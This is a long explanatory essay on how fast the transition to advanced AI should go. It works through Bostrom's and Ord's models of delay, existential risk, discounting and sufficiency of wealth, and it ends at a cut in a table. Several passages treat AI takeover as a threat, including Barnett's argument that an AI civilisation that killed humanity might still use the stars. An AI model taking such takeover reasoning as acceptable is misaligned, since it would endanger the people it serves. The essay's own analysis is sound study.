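# The Pace of the Transition to Advanced Technology, and How Much Material Abundance Is Enough

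## The two questions and the ideas needed to answer them

The transition to advanced AI is the period in which a civilisation develops, and reorganises around, AI that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all tasks. Its later stages may include superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that such AI would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They think this could bring much longer healthy lives, and a standard of living for everyone that today's billionaires would envy. They also think it could bring new weapons of mass destruction, a takeover by AI systems that nobody can control, or a takeover by a few people who control advanced AI.

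Anyone who takes both halves of that forecast seriously has to ask when a slower transition is worth the benefits it postpones. The answer depends partly on a second question, whether there is a level of resources past which more wealth adds little to anyone's life. If there is, reaching still greater wealth a few years sooner also adds little; otherwise, those few years could be worth a great deal.

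Pacing means deliberately setting the speed of the transition by slowing or briefly stopping some of its steps. A pause is a more drastic measure that completely stops development or deployment for a limited time.

### A family with two roads

Suppose a family knows it will be rich once it reaches a city across a mountain range. It can cross by a high pass in ten years, with a one in ten chance that everyone dies. Or it can cross in fifteen years, when a better road will be finished and the chance will be one in twenty.

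Suppose a year of the family's present life counts as 1 and a year of rich life counts as R. Over the next fifty years, crossing early gives ten ordinary years and a 90% chance of forty rich ones, for an expected total of 10 + 36R. Waiting gives fifteen ordinary years and a 95% chance of thirty-five rich ones, for an expected total of 15 + 33.25R. Crossing early is better only if R is above roughly 1.8.

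So the family cannot pick a date until it knows how much better wealth would make each year. With the same roads in both cases, taking the pass is better, by 370 to 347.5, if wealth would make each year ten times as good. If wealth would make each year only 1.5 times as good, waiting is slightly better, by 64.9 to 64.

Other inputs can also change the answer. A family that cares about five hundred years of descendants should wait whatever the value of R, because waiting takes up only five of those years, while taking the pass adds a one-in-twenty chance of losing nearly all of them. An eighty-year-old grandmother, who will probably be dead by year fifteen, may well prefer the pass. If the engineers never finish their road, the family will have waited five years for nothing. These numbers are invented and don't resolve any question about AI, but much of the disagreement over the real transition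 is about one of these inputs.

### Arriving later, never arriving, arriving somewhere else

The family could wait and arrive later, die on the pass and never arrive, or take a wrong fork and arrive on time in a worse place, settling in a city where a single landlord owns every house. These outcomes involve losses of very different sizes, though they are easy to confuse when talking about AI.

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes delay from extinction and from a change of direction by drawing humanity's future as a curve. The horizontal axis is time, the height is the value of human life as a whole at each moment, and the area under the curve is the total value of the future. A delay shifts the rest of the curve to the right, so every later stage arrives late by the same number of years. Ord calls the opposite shift, which brings every later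 stage forward by a fixed time, an advancement. Extinction ends the curve. A change of direction alters its shape, as when a society settles permanently on worse values than it might have had.

An advancement also differs from a lasting change in the rate of progress, which Ord calls a speed-up. With a speed-up of 1 per cent, humanity achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. The lead from a speed-up therefore keeps growing, while the lead from an advancement stays fixed.

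Advancements and speed-ups are easy to confuse. Ord thinks farming was probably an advancement, so whoever developed it early only moved the date, even though it greatly quickened everything that followed. His reason is that people invented farming independently in at least five parts of the world, so if one group had failed, others would still have succeeded. A company that holds back an AI system may likewise cause only a delay. If a rival would build the same system eight months later, the world is delayed by eight months, with no lasting change of speed.

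The EA Forum's short reference entry *Speeding up development* credits Nick Beckstead with a related distinction in 2013, between speeding up development and changing its trajectory. Ord (2024), in *On the value of advancing progress*, describes changing the trajectory as "changing where we are going, rather than just how soon we get there".

In practice, changing when advanced technology arrives can also change who benefits from it and what it leads to. Anyone who dies during a five-year delay never gets the benefits. Real slowdowns and accelerations also affect some processes more than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if every historical process sped up equally, the same events would happen faster. But if technology speeds up while human thought and the timetables of institutions stay the same, people make different decisions. Slowing technology alone has the reverse effect.

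### Kinds of risk

An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be horrifying, but it would not be an existential catastrophe, because the survivors could rebuild.

EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* distinguishes two kinds of risk and traces the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. For example, without any means of deflection, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes with each advance to a more powerful technology, however long the advance takes. The standard example is the first deployment of a superintelligence that its makers cannot control. State risk is a reason to leave the dangerous condition soon,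 but with step risk, the case for hurrying or waiting depends on whether waiting makes the step safer.

Many choices involve both a risk that accumulates over time and a risk taken once. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Each day without surgery carries a small chance of a fatal cardiac event, and those chances add up. The operation carries a much larger chance of death, but the patient faces it only once. A more skilful surgeon might also become available later.

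AI may not belong wholly on the operating-table side of this comparison. Bostrom describes a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones in which AI carries a constant yearly risk of extinction for as long as people run it, which makes this a state risk. In that model, the main decision is how long to keep AI running, rather than when to launch it.

### Whose benefits count, and for how much

The person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. The impersonal view also counts the good lives of people whose existence depends on our choices. Suppose a woman is born in 2150 because her great-grandparents met at a laboratory that would never have opened under a slower transition. Her happy life is a reason to favour the faster transition on the impersonal view, but not on the person-affecting view, because nobody would have missed out if she had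 never existed.

Her case is less unusual than it looks. Bostrom (2003) notes in *Astronomical Waste* that any action with a significant effect on the future typically changes which sperm fertilises which egg, and so who comes to exist. The person-affecting view therefore leaves out nearly everyone in the distant future, and the choice between the two views determines how much of Ord's curve counts.

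A discount rate is the yearly rate at which future benefits get less weight because they come later. At 3 per cent a year, a benefit 23 years away counts for about half as much as the same benefit today. People discount for several reasons, and Ord separates them with some care:

- Money that arrives early can earn interest, and money that arrives late usually goes to people who are richer by then and gain less from it. These are reasons to discount dollars. They are not reasons to discount happiness or health.
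- A person may not live to enjoy a late benefit. An analyst who already models the chance of death separately should not count it again here.
- Some people may simply prefer good things sooner, as a child might take one treat now over two later. Economists call this pure time preference.

Ord sets pure time preference at zero, which he describes as the consensus among moral philosophers. He also cites experiments in which people were roughly indifferent to when others received benefits. Bostrom, who considers the interests of people alive today, uses 3 per cent as his middle case. Each choice is defensible for its author's question, but their results are not directly comparable.

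Diminishing value of consumption means that an extra unit is worth less to a person who already consumes more. A hundred dollars can feed a poor household for weeks, but a millionaire may not notice it. Economists measure how fast the value falls with a number called utility curvature, written γ. In the usual formula, the value of one more unit is proportional to c^(−γ), where c is what the person already consumes. If one person consumes ten times as much as another, an extra dollar is worth the same to both when γ is 0, a tenth as much to the richer person when γ is 1, and a hundredth as much when γ is 2. In the story of the mountain pass, a higher γ means a lower R.

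Satiation, a stronger idea, is the point at which more of a good adds no value, or almost none. Under the formula above, an extra dollar always adds some value, though when γ is above 1 the total approaches a ceiling as wealth grows. A sufficiency threshold is a level of resources proposed as enough for a good life or a good society. Such a proposal can rest on satiation, but someone could also say that a society has enough in the sense that other things now matter more, even though its members would still enjoy having more.

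### From the stationary state to the debate of 2026

Economists were arguing about how much wealth is enough long before anyone worried about the timing of AI. John Stuart Mill took up the question in 1848 in *The Principles of Political Economy*. Political economists of the time believed that growth would eventually end in a "stationary state", in which capital and population no longer increase, and most of them disliked the prospect. Adam Smith had assumed that ordinary people would live meagerly in such a state. J. R. M'Culloch measured prosperity by how rapidly wealth was rising, so by his measure prosperity would end when growth did.

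Mill was inclined to think the stationary state would be a considerable improvement. He disliked a social life of "trampling, crushing, elbowing, and treading on each other's heels", and thought the best condition was one in which "while no one is poor, no one desires to be richer". He wrote that more production was still an important goal in poor countries, but that the most advanced ones needed better distribution, along with restraint on population so that greater numbers did not use up the gains. He suggested capping what any person may receive by gift or inheritance at enough for a moderate independence. He also feared what endless growth would do to solitude and wild nature.

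He qualified his position in ways that admirers sometimes leave out. He preferred a struggle for riches to idleness and decay, at least until people learned to want better things. He also accepted that a country must not fall far behind its neighbours in production if it is to stay independent. Proposals to slow AI now raise a similar worry.

An obvious objection to Mill is that if Britain had stopped growing in 1848, it would have done so before antibiotics were discovered. Mill had a partial answer, because he meant only capital and population to stop growing. Moral and social progress would continue, and the industrial arts would keep improving. Those improvements would shorten work, which he doubted any machine had yet done for anyone. But he did not show that invention would continue at a useful pace once capital stopped growing.

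In 1930 John Maynard Keynes forecast that within about a century the richer countries would nearly solve the problem of material need. Bostrom's 2003 paper addressed timing, and argued that for a utilitarian who counts all future lives, making sure that humanity reaches advanced technology matters far more than reaching it early. Economists then began to connect the timing of the transition with the value of wealth. In 2007 Robert Hall and Charles Jones pointed out, in Bostrom's summary, that as societies grow richer, extra consumption loses value quickly while extra years of life do not, so people spend a rising share of income on staying alive.

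AI has since made the question of timing practical. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that four years earlier models could hardly write a working line of code, and that they now wrote most of the software at the leading AI firms. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported that a system running an unreleased Anthropic model had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem, open since 2008, about the power of quantum computers, and that a proof-checking program had accepted every step. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of the companies with the most capable models, says that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research itself.

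The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower gains in capability, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race was likely to lead to bad outcomes but questioned whether the industry should police itself, noting that Amodei's company was winning that race. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that at the end of November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model until at least January.

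In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants AI development to slow down but considers stopping it infeasible and undesirable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone and want governments to enforce a global ban, although Bostrom reads them as favouring superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. In his own 2026 paper, Bostrom sets aside future generations and considers what would be best for people now alive. Under many of the assumptions he tries, it is best to move quickly until the technology is ready and then pause briefly before putting it fully to use.

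## The cost of delay measured over humanity's whole future

Bostrom's 2003 paper is mainly about future generations, whom he leaves out of his 2026 paper. He had meant the newer paper to cover the impersonal view, which counts every future life, as well, but put that off to future work that he says "might never get done". The 2003 calculation is therefore still the place to start for that view.

### Ten trillion lives a second

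Bostrom begins with the stars that already shine where no one lives. If people could live good lives around them, then every year of delay in settling there is a year of good lives lost. To estimate the loss, he assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10^13 (ten trillion) stars.

Bostrom's cautious estimate assumes biological people. If 10^10 of them, a little more than the Earth's present population, can live around an average star, the supercluster can hold 10^23 at once. If each lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10^23 lives. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10^13 lives a second, which he reports as "over 10^13".

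His larger estimate assumes simulated people, whose minds run on computers. He uses other writers' estimates of 10^42 operations per second for a planet-sized computer powered by one star, and 10^17 or fewer for a human brain. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^25 minds per star, or 10^38 across the supercluster. The loss is then about 3 × 10^28 lives a second, which he rounds up to 10^29. He also mentions an estimate of 10^46 lives a century, based on the rate at which usable energy runs down, but does not rely on it because no known technology could capture all that energy.

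Bostrom says the exact numbers matter less than how large they are. They still depend on assuming that the lives are worth living and that one person's happiness does not count for less because many other happy people exist. He allows that some of what matters, such as diversity, may grow more slowly than population, as long as another significant part grows in proportion to it. Whether value grows in proportion to resources is a separate dispute. He also limits himself to one supercluster, partly because it is less certain that nobody else will have settled a larger region first.

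### From haste to safety

Counting only the cost of delay favors moving as fast as possible, since bringing settlement forward by one second would add ten trillion lives. But Bostrom points out that this calculation leaves out the chance that settlement never happens, and that including it reverses the conclusion.

Suppose a settled future would last T years and humanity has a probability p of reaching it. A delay of D years shortens the settled future to T − D, but raises the probability by one percentage point. The delay breaks even when

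(p + 0.01)(T − D) = pT, which gives D = 0.01T / (p + 0.01).

Galaxies last for billions of years, so one billion years is a modest value for T. If p starts at 99%, raising it by one percentage point is worth a delay of exactly 10 million years. If p starts at 80%, the same increase is worth about 12 million years, and at 50%, nearly 20 million. These figures match Bostrom's statement that one percentage point less existential risk is worth a delay of "over 10 million years". He concludes that for a utilitarian who counts all future lives, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

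By the same equation, a five-year delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by about five in a billion. On this view, whether a delay of a few years makes survival more or less likely matters far more than how long it lasts. A fifty-year pause would be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by one in a million, and even a one-week pause would do more harm than good if it raised the risk by that much.

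The ten-million-year figure is the length of delay that would lose as much as one percentage point of extinction risk. It doesn't show how long humanity could safely wait, because the equation ignores everything else that might go wrong in the meantime. If humanity ran a 1% risk of extinction in each century of waiting, a single century would cancel the one-point reduction in risk that the delay was supposed to achieve. Background risk of this kind limits any wait that people could actually choose far more tightly than the lifetime of the stars does.

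### What the expanding universe takes away

Bostrom's sum counts starlight that nobody uses. Delay also puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach, because space is expanding ever faster and carrying them away. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how fast this happens. He defines the "affectable universe" as everything that a signal sent from Earth today could eventually reach. It is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies.

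The radius of the reachable region, measured against the galaxies themselves, shrinks by about one light year every year. The volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is about three parts in 16.5 billion, or roughly one part in 5 billion. That is about three galaxies a year. A million-year delay would lose 0.02% of the galaxies now within reach, ten million years 0.2%, and a billion years about 20%. After some 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group, which gravity holds together, would still be within reach.

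After a delay of 50 million years, 1% of the galaxies we could otherwise reach would be lost. If that were the only loss from delay, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would justify waiting at least 50 million years. This is five times Bostrom's figure, so his estimate looks cautious. The proportion lost is much the same for any spacecraft speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light, so the result does not depend on assuming very fast spacecraft.

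A five-year delay would put about fifteen galaxies permanently out of reach, which is a large loss in absolute terms. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) considers whether such losses should push humanity towards "a grand strategy of haste", and answers that the loss should be judged as a share of all the galaxies humanity could reach. This is the right comparison when delay would improve humanity's chance of survival, because survival affects every one of those galaxies. Ord also says that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved what civilisation achieves in each galaxy by one part in 5 billion.

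The wasted starlight may matter less than Bostrom's opening image suggests. Ord notes that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter spiralling into a black hole radiates 5.7%. A civilisation that could use such a source would lose relatively little from the starlight that escaped before it arrived. Ord also describes a proposal, disputed by other researchers, to gather resources early and save them until the universe is much colder and each step of computation needs less energy. If this worked, a late start would waste very little apart from the galaxies that had moved out of reach.

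All this assumes the standard cosmological model, in which the density of the energy driving the expansion stays constant. Current measurements fit that model but do not rule out every alternative. If the acceleration stopped, the limit on reachable galaxies could disappear, and delay would then no longer cause this loss. If the expansion became faster than exponential, it would eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, and humanity would lose more by delaying.

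### A year earlier on the curve

Bostrom compares arriving late with never arriving. Toby Ord's curve of humanity's value over time makes it possible to ask what one year of delay or haste is worth if the chance of catastrophe stays the same. The curve only works if value can be added up and each part of it belongs to a particular time. Many moral theories meet these conditions, including some person-affecting ones, but a theory that judges history by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives does not.

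Ord writes v(t) for the height of the curve at time t, and τ for the time when humanity's future ends. The total value V is then:

V = ∫ v(t) dt, from 0 to τ.

If all kinds of progress jump ahead by a short time δt, humanity skips the first slice of the curve, which is δt wide and about as high as today's level, v₀. The effect at the other end of the curve depends on what causes humanity's end.

If something external fixes the date of humanity's end, such as the death of the stars, then advancing development by δt lets humanity reach the old final level early and spend the remaining time at about that level, v(τ). Humanity skips a period of the same length at about v₀, so total value changes by approximately (v(τ) − v₀)δt. If humanity's own development causes the end, for example through a fatal invention, then the end also comes earlier by δt. Humanity gains no extra period to make up for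 the one it skipped, and total value changes by approximately −v₀δt.

In a simple example, a civilisation lasts only five years. Its value rises from 1 to 10, and would have stayed at 10 in a sixth year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 24 |
| One year ahead, end date fixed | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 33 |
| One year ahead, end comes forward too | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | – | 23 |

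If the civilisation's end date is fixed, skipping ahead a year replaces a year worth 1 with a year worth 10, a gain of 9. If the end also comes a year earlier, the civilisation loses the year worth 1 and gets nothing in return. This loss is easy to miss because people in each of the first four years are better off than they would have been. Ord compares it to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song overall.

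A one-year delay reduces the total value of humanity's future if the date when that future ends is fixed. If the delay also pushes the end back by a year, it adds a year at today's level of value. Bostrom's calculation assumes a fixed end date, since the stars will burn out at the same time no matter when people reach them.

The length of the future does not appear in either formula. If the civilisation in the table spent a million years at level 10 before a fixed end, getting there a year sooner would still add only 9. Raising its chance of survival by one in a million would add about 10, because that chance multiplies the value of the whole million years. Ord thinks the small improvement in survival is much easier to achieve, since bringing all progress forward by a year might take something like a year's work by everyone alive. If the future lasted a billion years, the same improvement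 in survival would add about 10,000, while getting to level 10 a year sooner would still add 9.

### Betting on the kind of ending

Nobody knows which kind of ending humanity faces, and Ord does not try to guess. Overuse of natural resources, institutional decay and nuclear war are moving ends, while asteroids and dying stars are fixed ones. If the chance of a fixed end is q, the expected gain from a year's advancement is q × v(τ) − v₀, which is positive whenever q is greater than v₀/v(τ). When the final level, v(τ), is ten times today's level, v₀, as in the table, the expected gain is positive if the chance of a fixed end is more than 10%.

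The essay *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* uses similar reasoning to defend haste. A civilisation that destroys itself probably did not spread far, govern itself wisely or last long. Futures with a fixed end are therefore likely to be more valuable than those that end in self-destruction, so even if both are equally likely, it makes sense to act as though humanity's future has a fixed end.

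The essay also gives a case in which this bet fails. If futures with a moving end were 15 times as likely, and those with a fixed end only 10 times as valuable, it would favour slowing down. Under Ord's formulas, however, the total value of each kind of future doesn't matter, because when the end moves, a year's advancement loses one year at today's level, however valuable the rest of that future would have been. At odds of 15 to 1, advancement is worthwhile if the final level in the fixed-end futures is more than 16 times today's. Bostrom's estimates for a settled supercluster would put it trillions of times above that threshold.

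That result favors moving faster only if speed doesn't lower the odds of survival. With a million years at level 10, an extra one-in-a-million risk of early extinction would cancel the gain of 9. The essay acknowledges that moving faster may make self-destruction more likely, since people in a hurry reflect less and make more mistakes. A tiny increase in that risk outweighs the benefit of arriving a year early, whichever assumption about humanity's end is correct.

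### Impatience, and leads that fade

Bostrom says that his conclusion could survive some discounting of the future, but whether it does depends heavily on the rate. Under a discount rate of r a year, a delay of D years multiplies the value of everything after it by e^(−rD). If the chance of survival starts at 90%, one more percentage point is then worth a delay of about 0.011/r years. That is a little over four months at 3% a year and eleven years at 0.1%. To get back to ten million years, the rate has to fall to about one part in a billion. Someone who discounts future lives at an ordinary economic rate therefore need not accept anything like Bostrom's ranking of safety over speed. At 3%, a one-year delay would have to cut existential risk by nearly three percentage points to be worthwhile.

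Impatience can also reverse the result in the table. When the end comes earlier, the total drops from 24 to 23. But someone who gives each year 5 per cent less weight than the year before will slightly prefer the shorter history, because the good years come sooner. Ord finds this a troubling basis for supporting progress, since it amounts to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". Advocates of progress usually make the bigger claim that it improves the future, not just that people would like its benefits early.

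Bostrom admits that although utilitarians commonly reject discounting, it is unclear that they can avoid it if an action could affect an infinite number of people. Ord sidesteps the problem by considering only futures of finite length and then examining what happens as the length grows.

The formulas also assume that a head start lasts, but if only some fields jump ahead, the fields they depend on can hold them back until the lead disappears. Ord values a temporary lead at (v(e) − v₀)δt, where v(e) is the level reached when the lead runs out. In the five-year example, a lead that lasts three years gives 2, 4, 7, 7, 10, for a total of 30 and a gain of 6. One that disappears after the first year gives 2, 2, 4, 7, 10, for a gain of 1.

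A head start can be valuable without lasting forever, but it has to last until life is much better than it is now. If humanity's value will one day peak and decline, the best head start ends at the peak. Likewise, if a slower AI transition were followed by a period of catching up, the loss to the long future could be a small fraction of what the formula gives for a delay that is never made up.

### Could progress make the future longer?

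Faster progress might sooner give humanity the means to deflect an asteroid or survive a supervolcano, and so extend the curve as well as shift it. Ord accepts this possibility but doubts that it justifies faster progress in general. He says that natural threats pose little risk of extinction, while progress appears to be creating larger risks. He also regards the appeal to natural threats as a new argument that still needs to be made, about how long humanity will last rather than how good people's lives will be.

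However, small natural risks can matter a good deal in his framework. A typical species lasts about a million years, which suggests a natural risk of around one in a million a year. If progress brought complete protection from it a year sooner, that would save about a millionth of the whole future. For the civilisation with a million years at level 10, this is worth 10, slightly more than the head start itself, and for one with a billion years it is worth far more. But human-made risks count in the same way, so one extra chance in a million of a disaster caused by the technology would cancel the benefit.

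An advancement can also help by skipping a dangerous period. Ord notes that jumping ahead by a year can be worthwhile if it avoids the risk humanity would have run in that year, even when all the later risks come sooner. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make the related argument that faster growth can reduce total risk once a dangerous technology exists.

These replies all concern progress as a whole, but slowing AI would be more selective. Ord observes that if advancing everything were harmful but advancing some parts were good, then advancing the others would be worse than average. He thinks this might justify speeding up moral and institutional progress, and perhaps even delaying technology.

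### If AI would take humanity's place

Matthew Barnett, who wants AI development to go faster, thinks Bostrom's argument does not apply to AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave a planet with no intelligent life, but Barnett (2026) argues in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* that AI systems that killed everyone would presumably carry on, build their own civilisation and perhaps settle the galaxies. That would be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but the stars' resources would still be used. He would accept a one-year delay that cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because of the people who would die waiting for better medicine.

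Whether this works depends on how much an AI civilisation would be worth. Suppose it achieved 99% of the value of a future shaped by humans. Preventing the takeover would then save only the missing 1%, so reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a hundredth of Bostrom's delay, which is still 100,000 years. The justified delay would drop below ten years only if the AI civilisation fell short by less than one part in a million.

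Barnett has a stronger argument if he says that nobody can tell whether the AI civilisation would be better or worse. If the expected difference is zero, the enormous numbers cancel out and the interests of people alive today decide the matter. Some critics reply that AI systems might not be conscious, in which case their civilisation would contain nobody whose life could go well. Barnett thinks this gives biology a special status without justification. The takeover itself would also be a reason to doubt that the expected difference is zero, because AI systems that had killed eight billion people would be less likely than most to fill the galaxies with things those people had reason to value.

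Barnett also objects, more broadly, that nobody can predict effects over billions of years. Experts cannot agree on what a housing policy will do over thirty years, and he thinks most consequences of delaying AI will fade over time. To justify large sacrifices now, he says, supporters of delay would have to show that it would put the world on a lasting better path and not just postpone control by AI.

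This is a serious problem for claims about slightly better institutions or values, but much less so for claims about extinction, which is permanent. As Ord points out, people can act against an extinction risk in their own lifetimes, and if they fail, no one can repair the damage later. The case for delay then depends on a short-range forecast of whether it would make the catastrophe less likely. Barnett also doubts that it would, because he thinks technologies become safer mainly through use.

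### When a delay never ends

On Bostrom's definition, permanent stagnation can be an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies of it. The Earth should remain habitable for roughly another billion years. If ten billion people lived on it throughout that time, with present technology, there would be about 10^17 more human lives. But the population at any given moment would be one ten-trillionth of what Bostrom thinks the supercluster could hold. On his accounting, such a future loses almost as much as extinction does.

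This gives opponents of a pause an argument with the same structure as Bostrom's argument for safety. If humanity cannot settle the galaxies without advanced AI, then never building it would be an existential loss. Suppose a five-year pause lowered the risk of extinction by two percentage points but created a 0.5% chance that development would never restart. The net gain would be about 1.5 percentage points, which would still be worth vastly more than the five years lost. If the chance of never restarting were 3%, the pause would do more harm than good.

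However, the argument holds only if the stagnation is permanent. A ban that lasted a thousand years would put about one in five million of the reachable galaxies out of reach. On the impersonal view, even a slightly safer transition would easily justify that loss. A long ban becomes an existential loss mainly if something else destroys humanity before the ban ends. Works in Progress' *The Risks of Stagnation* argues that a stagnant world would remain in great danger until a nuclear war or an environmental catastrophe destroyed it. If the risk were 1% a century, humanity would have about a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years and a 37% chance of lasting ten thousand.

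The level at which progress stops also matters. Ord's criticism of advancing progress leaves open whether progress is better than stasis, and in his framework a halt at a high level can be very good. If an invention would end the five-year civilisation in the table, the civilisation does best to climb to level 10, stop short of that invention, and stay there. A hundred further years at that level would add 1,000 to a total of 24. People would have to recognise the fatal invention before anyone made it, and keep everyone from making it for as long as the halt lasted.

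## The cost of delay to people alive today

On the impersonal view, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it raises humanity's chance of survival by only about one part in a billion. On the person-affecting view, the loss from a year's delay is far greater, because many people now alive will die during it. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a superintelligence that could cure disease and reverse ageing might save most of them. In a paper released in February 2026, Bostrom examines how much risk people should accept on that view and how long they should wait.

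He starts with a model that is much too simple and then adds complications. Throughout, a "launch" means putting superintelligence into full use, and a "catastrophe" means the launch kills everyone.

### Launch now or never

Suppose the only choice is to launch superintelligence today or never to build it. Bostrom puts average remaining life without it at 40 years, roughly the gap between world life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it still raises life expectancy when

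(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumption of 1,400 remaining years of life after a successful launch. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 people would otherwise have, the threshold would be 33%. It would rise to 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good, and to 93% if it were ten times as good. Bostrom also assumes that everybody gets the new medicine. If only one person in a hundred got it, average remaining life after a successful launch would be about 54 years, and the threshold would be about 25%.

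The model leaves out outcomes worse than death, although medicine that can repair any body could also keep a prisoner alive and in pain for centuries. It also values a life of 1,400 years the same as 35 lives of 40 years, gives no weight to anyone unborn, and rules out waiting until the launch is safer.

### How long to wait

In the second model people can wait while safety research lowers the risk. Bostrom finds the launch date that gives people now alive the most expected years of life:

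t* = (1/r) ln[ p0(m0 + r) / (m0 − m1) ]

- t* is the best number of years to wait.
- p0 is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- m0 is the yearly death rate before the launch, set at 1/40, or 0.025.
- m1 is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, set at 1/1,400, or about 0.0007.
- r is the speed at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a share g of its current level each year, r = −ln(1 − g), so a fall of 10% a year gives an r of 0.105.

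If the number inside the square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero.

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the bracket comes to 0.5 × 0.1304 / 0.0243, or 2.68. Its natural logarithm is 0.987, and dividing by 0.105 gives a wait of 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to just under 19%. People can expect to live about another 910 years with this wait, compared with 700 if the launch is immediate.

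Under the formula, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to about 19%, because by then waiting lowers the risk too slowly to justify the deaths in the meantime. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by about five percentage points, while 2.5% of people die, half of whom a launch would have killed anyway. Once the risk is down to 19%, another year lowers it by less than two points, and 2.5% of people still die. If everyone waited thirty years, the risk would be about 2%, but more than half of those alive at the start would be dead. Expected remaining life, counted from today, would be about 670 years, which is less than if they launched immediately.

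The best wait varies in an odd way with the speed of safety progress. These figures come from the same formula:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none |
| 3% | 44% | 4.4 years |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

When safety progress is very slow, a year of waiting loses as many lives as ever and makes the launch hardly any safer, so there is little reason to wait. The wait is also short when progress is very fast, because the safety work is soon done. The longest waits come at rates in between, and with a starting risk of 50% they are always under ten years. A higher starting risk can make them longer. At 95%, with the risk falling by 1% a year, the formula gives 31.4 years (Bostrom's table has 14.3, apparently a misprint).

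The 1,400 years matter less here than in the first model. If a successful launch made people immortal, the launch risk in the 10% row would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%, because people who die waiting lose the same extra years of life as people who die in a failed launch. But if superintelligence added only 20 years of life, it would be best to wait almost 20 years, until the risk was about 6%.

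The death rate is the number most open to challenge. Bostrom gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year because that produces an average of 40 more years of life. Real deaths are concentrated in old age, and the 62 million people who die each year are less than 0.8% of the world's eight billion. For a short delay, the model therefore has about three times too many deaths. The rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but over the next decade or two 1% is closer to the truth than 2.5%. With a 1% rate, the wait in the example grows from 9.4 years to about 17, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to 8%. Over a wait of many decades, the model has too few deaths, since hardly anyone now alive will live past 100.

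### Impatience, better lives and the thousandth year

At a discount rate of 3%, the 1,400 years after a successful launch count as only about 33 years, and the 40 years without one as about 18. This lowers the first model's threshold from 97% to 44%. In the timing model, Bostrom adds the discount rate to m0 + r in the numerator, which lengthens the wait in the example from 9.4 years to 11.3. The effect is much larger when safety improves slowly. For a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years.

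Superintelligence might also make each year of life better, which favours an earlier launch. If life afterwards is twice as good, the best wait falls to 6.7 years, and if it is ten times as good, to 4.1. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, people should still wait about 3.6 years, because they have to survive the launch to enjoy it. The value of great wealth therefore has only a limited effect on the best date, and improvements beyond tenfold move it by about six months at most. When the gap in quality is large, impatience favours launching earlier rather than later, because an impatient person dislikes waiting for the better life.

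Bostrom then considers that a person's thousandth year may be worth less to them than their fiftieth. He observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. To model this, he applies utility curvature to years of life instead of consumption, so that x years have a value proportional to x^(1−γ). Studies in health economics suggest a γ of about 0.26. With life twice as good and a 3% discount rate, this raises the best wait from 6.7 years to 8.4.

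A γ of 0.26 still describes someone very willing to take risks, who would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death for a chance to double their remaining life. Anyone who finds the odds of a coin flip far too poor for this gamble has a higher γ. Bostrom's highest value, 0.35, adds only about seven months to the wait, but someone with that value would still accept a 36% chance of death.

For a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the changes add up as follows:

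| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 15% |
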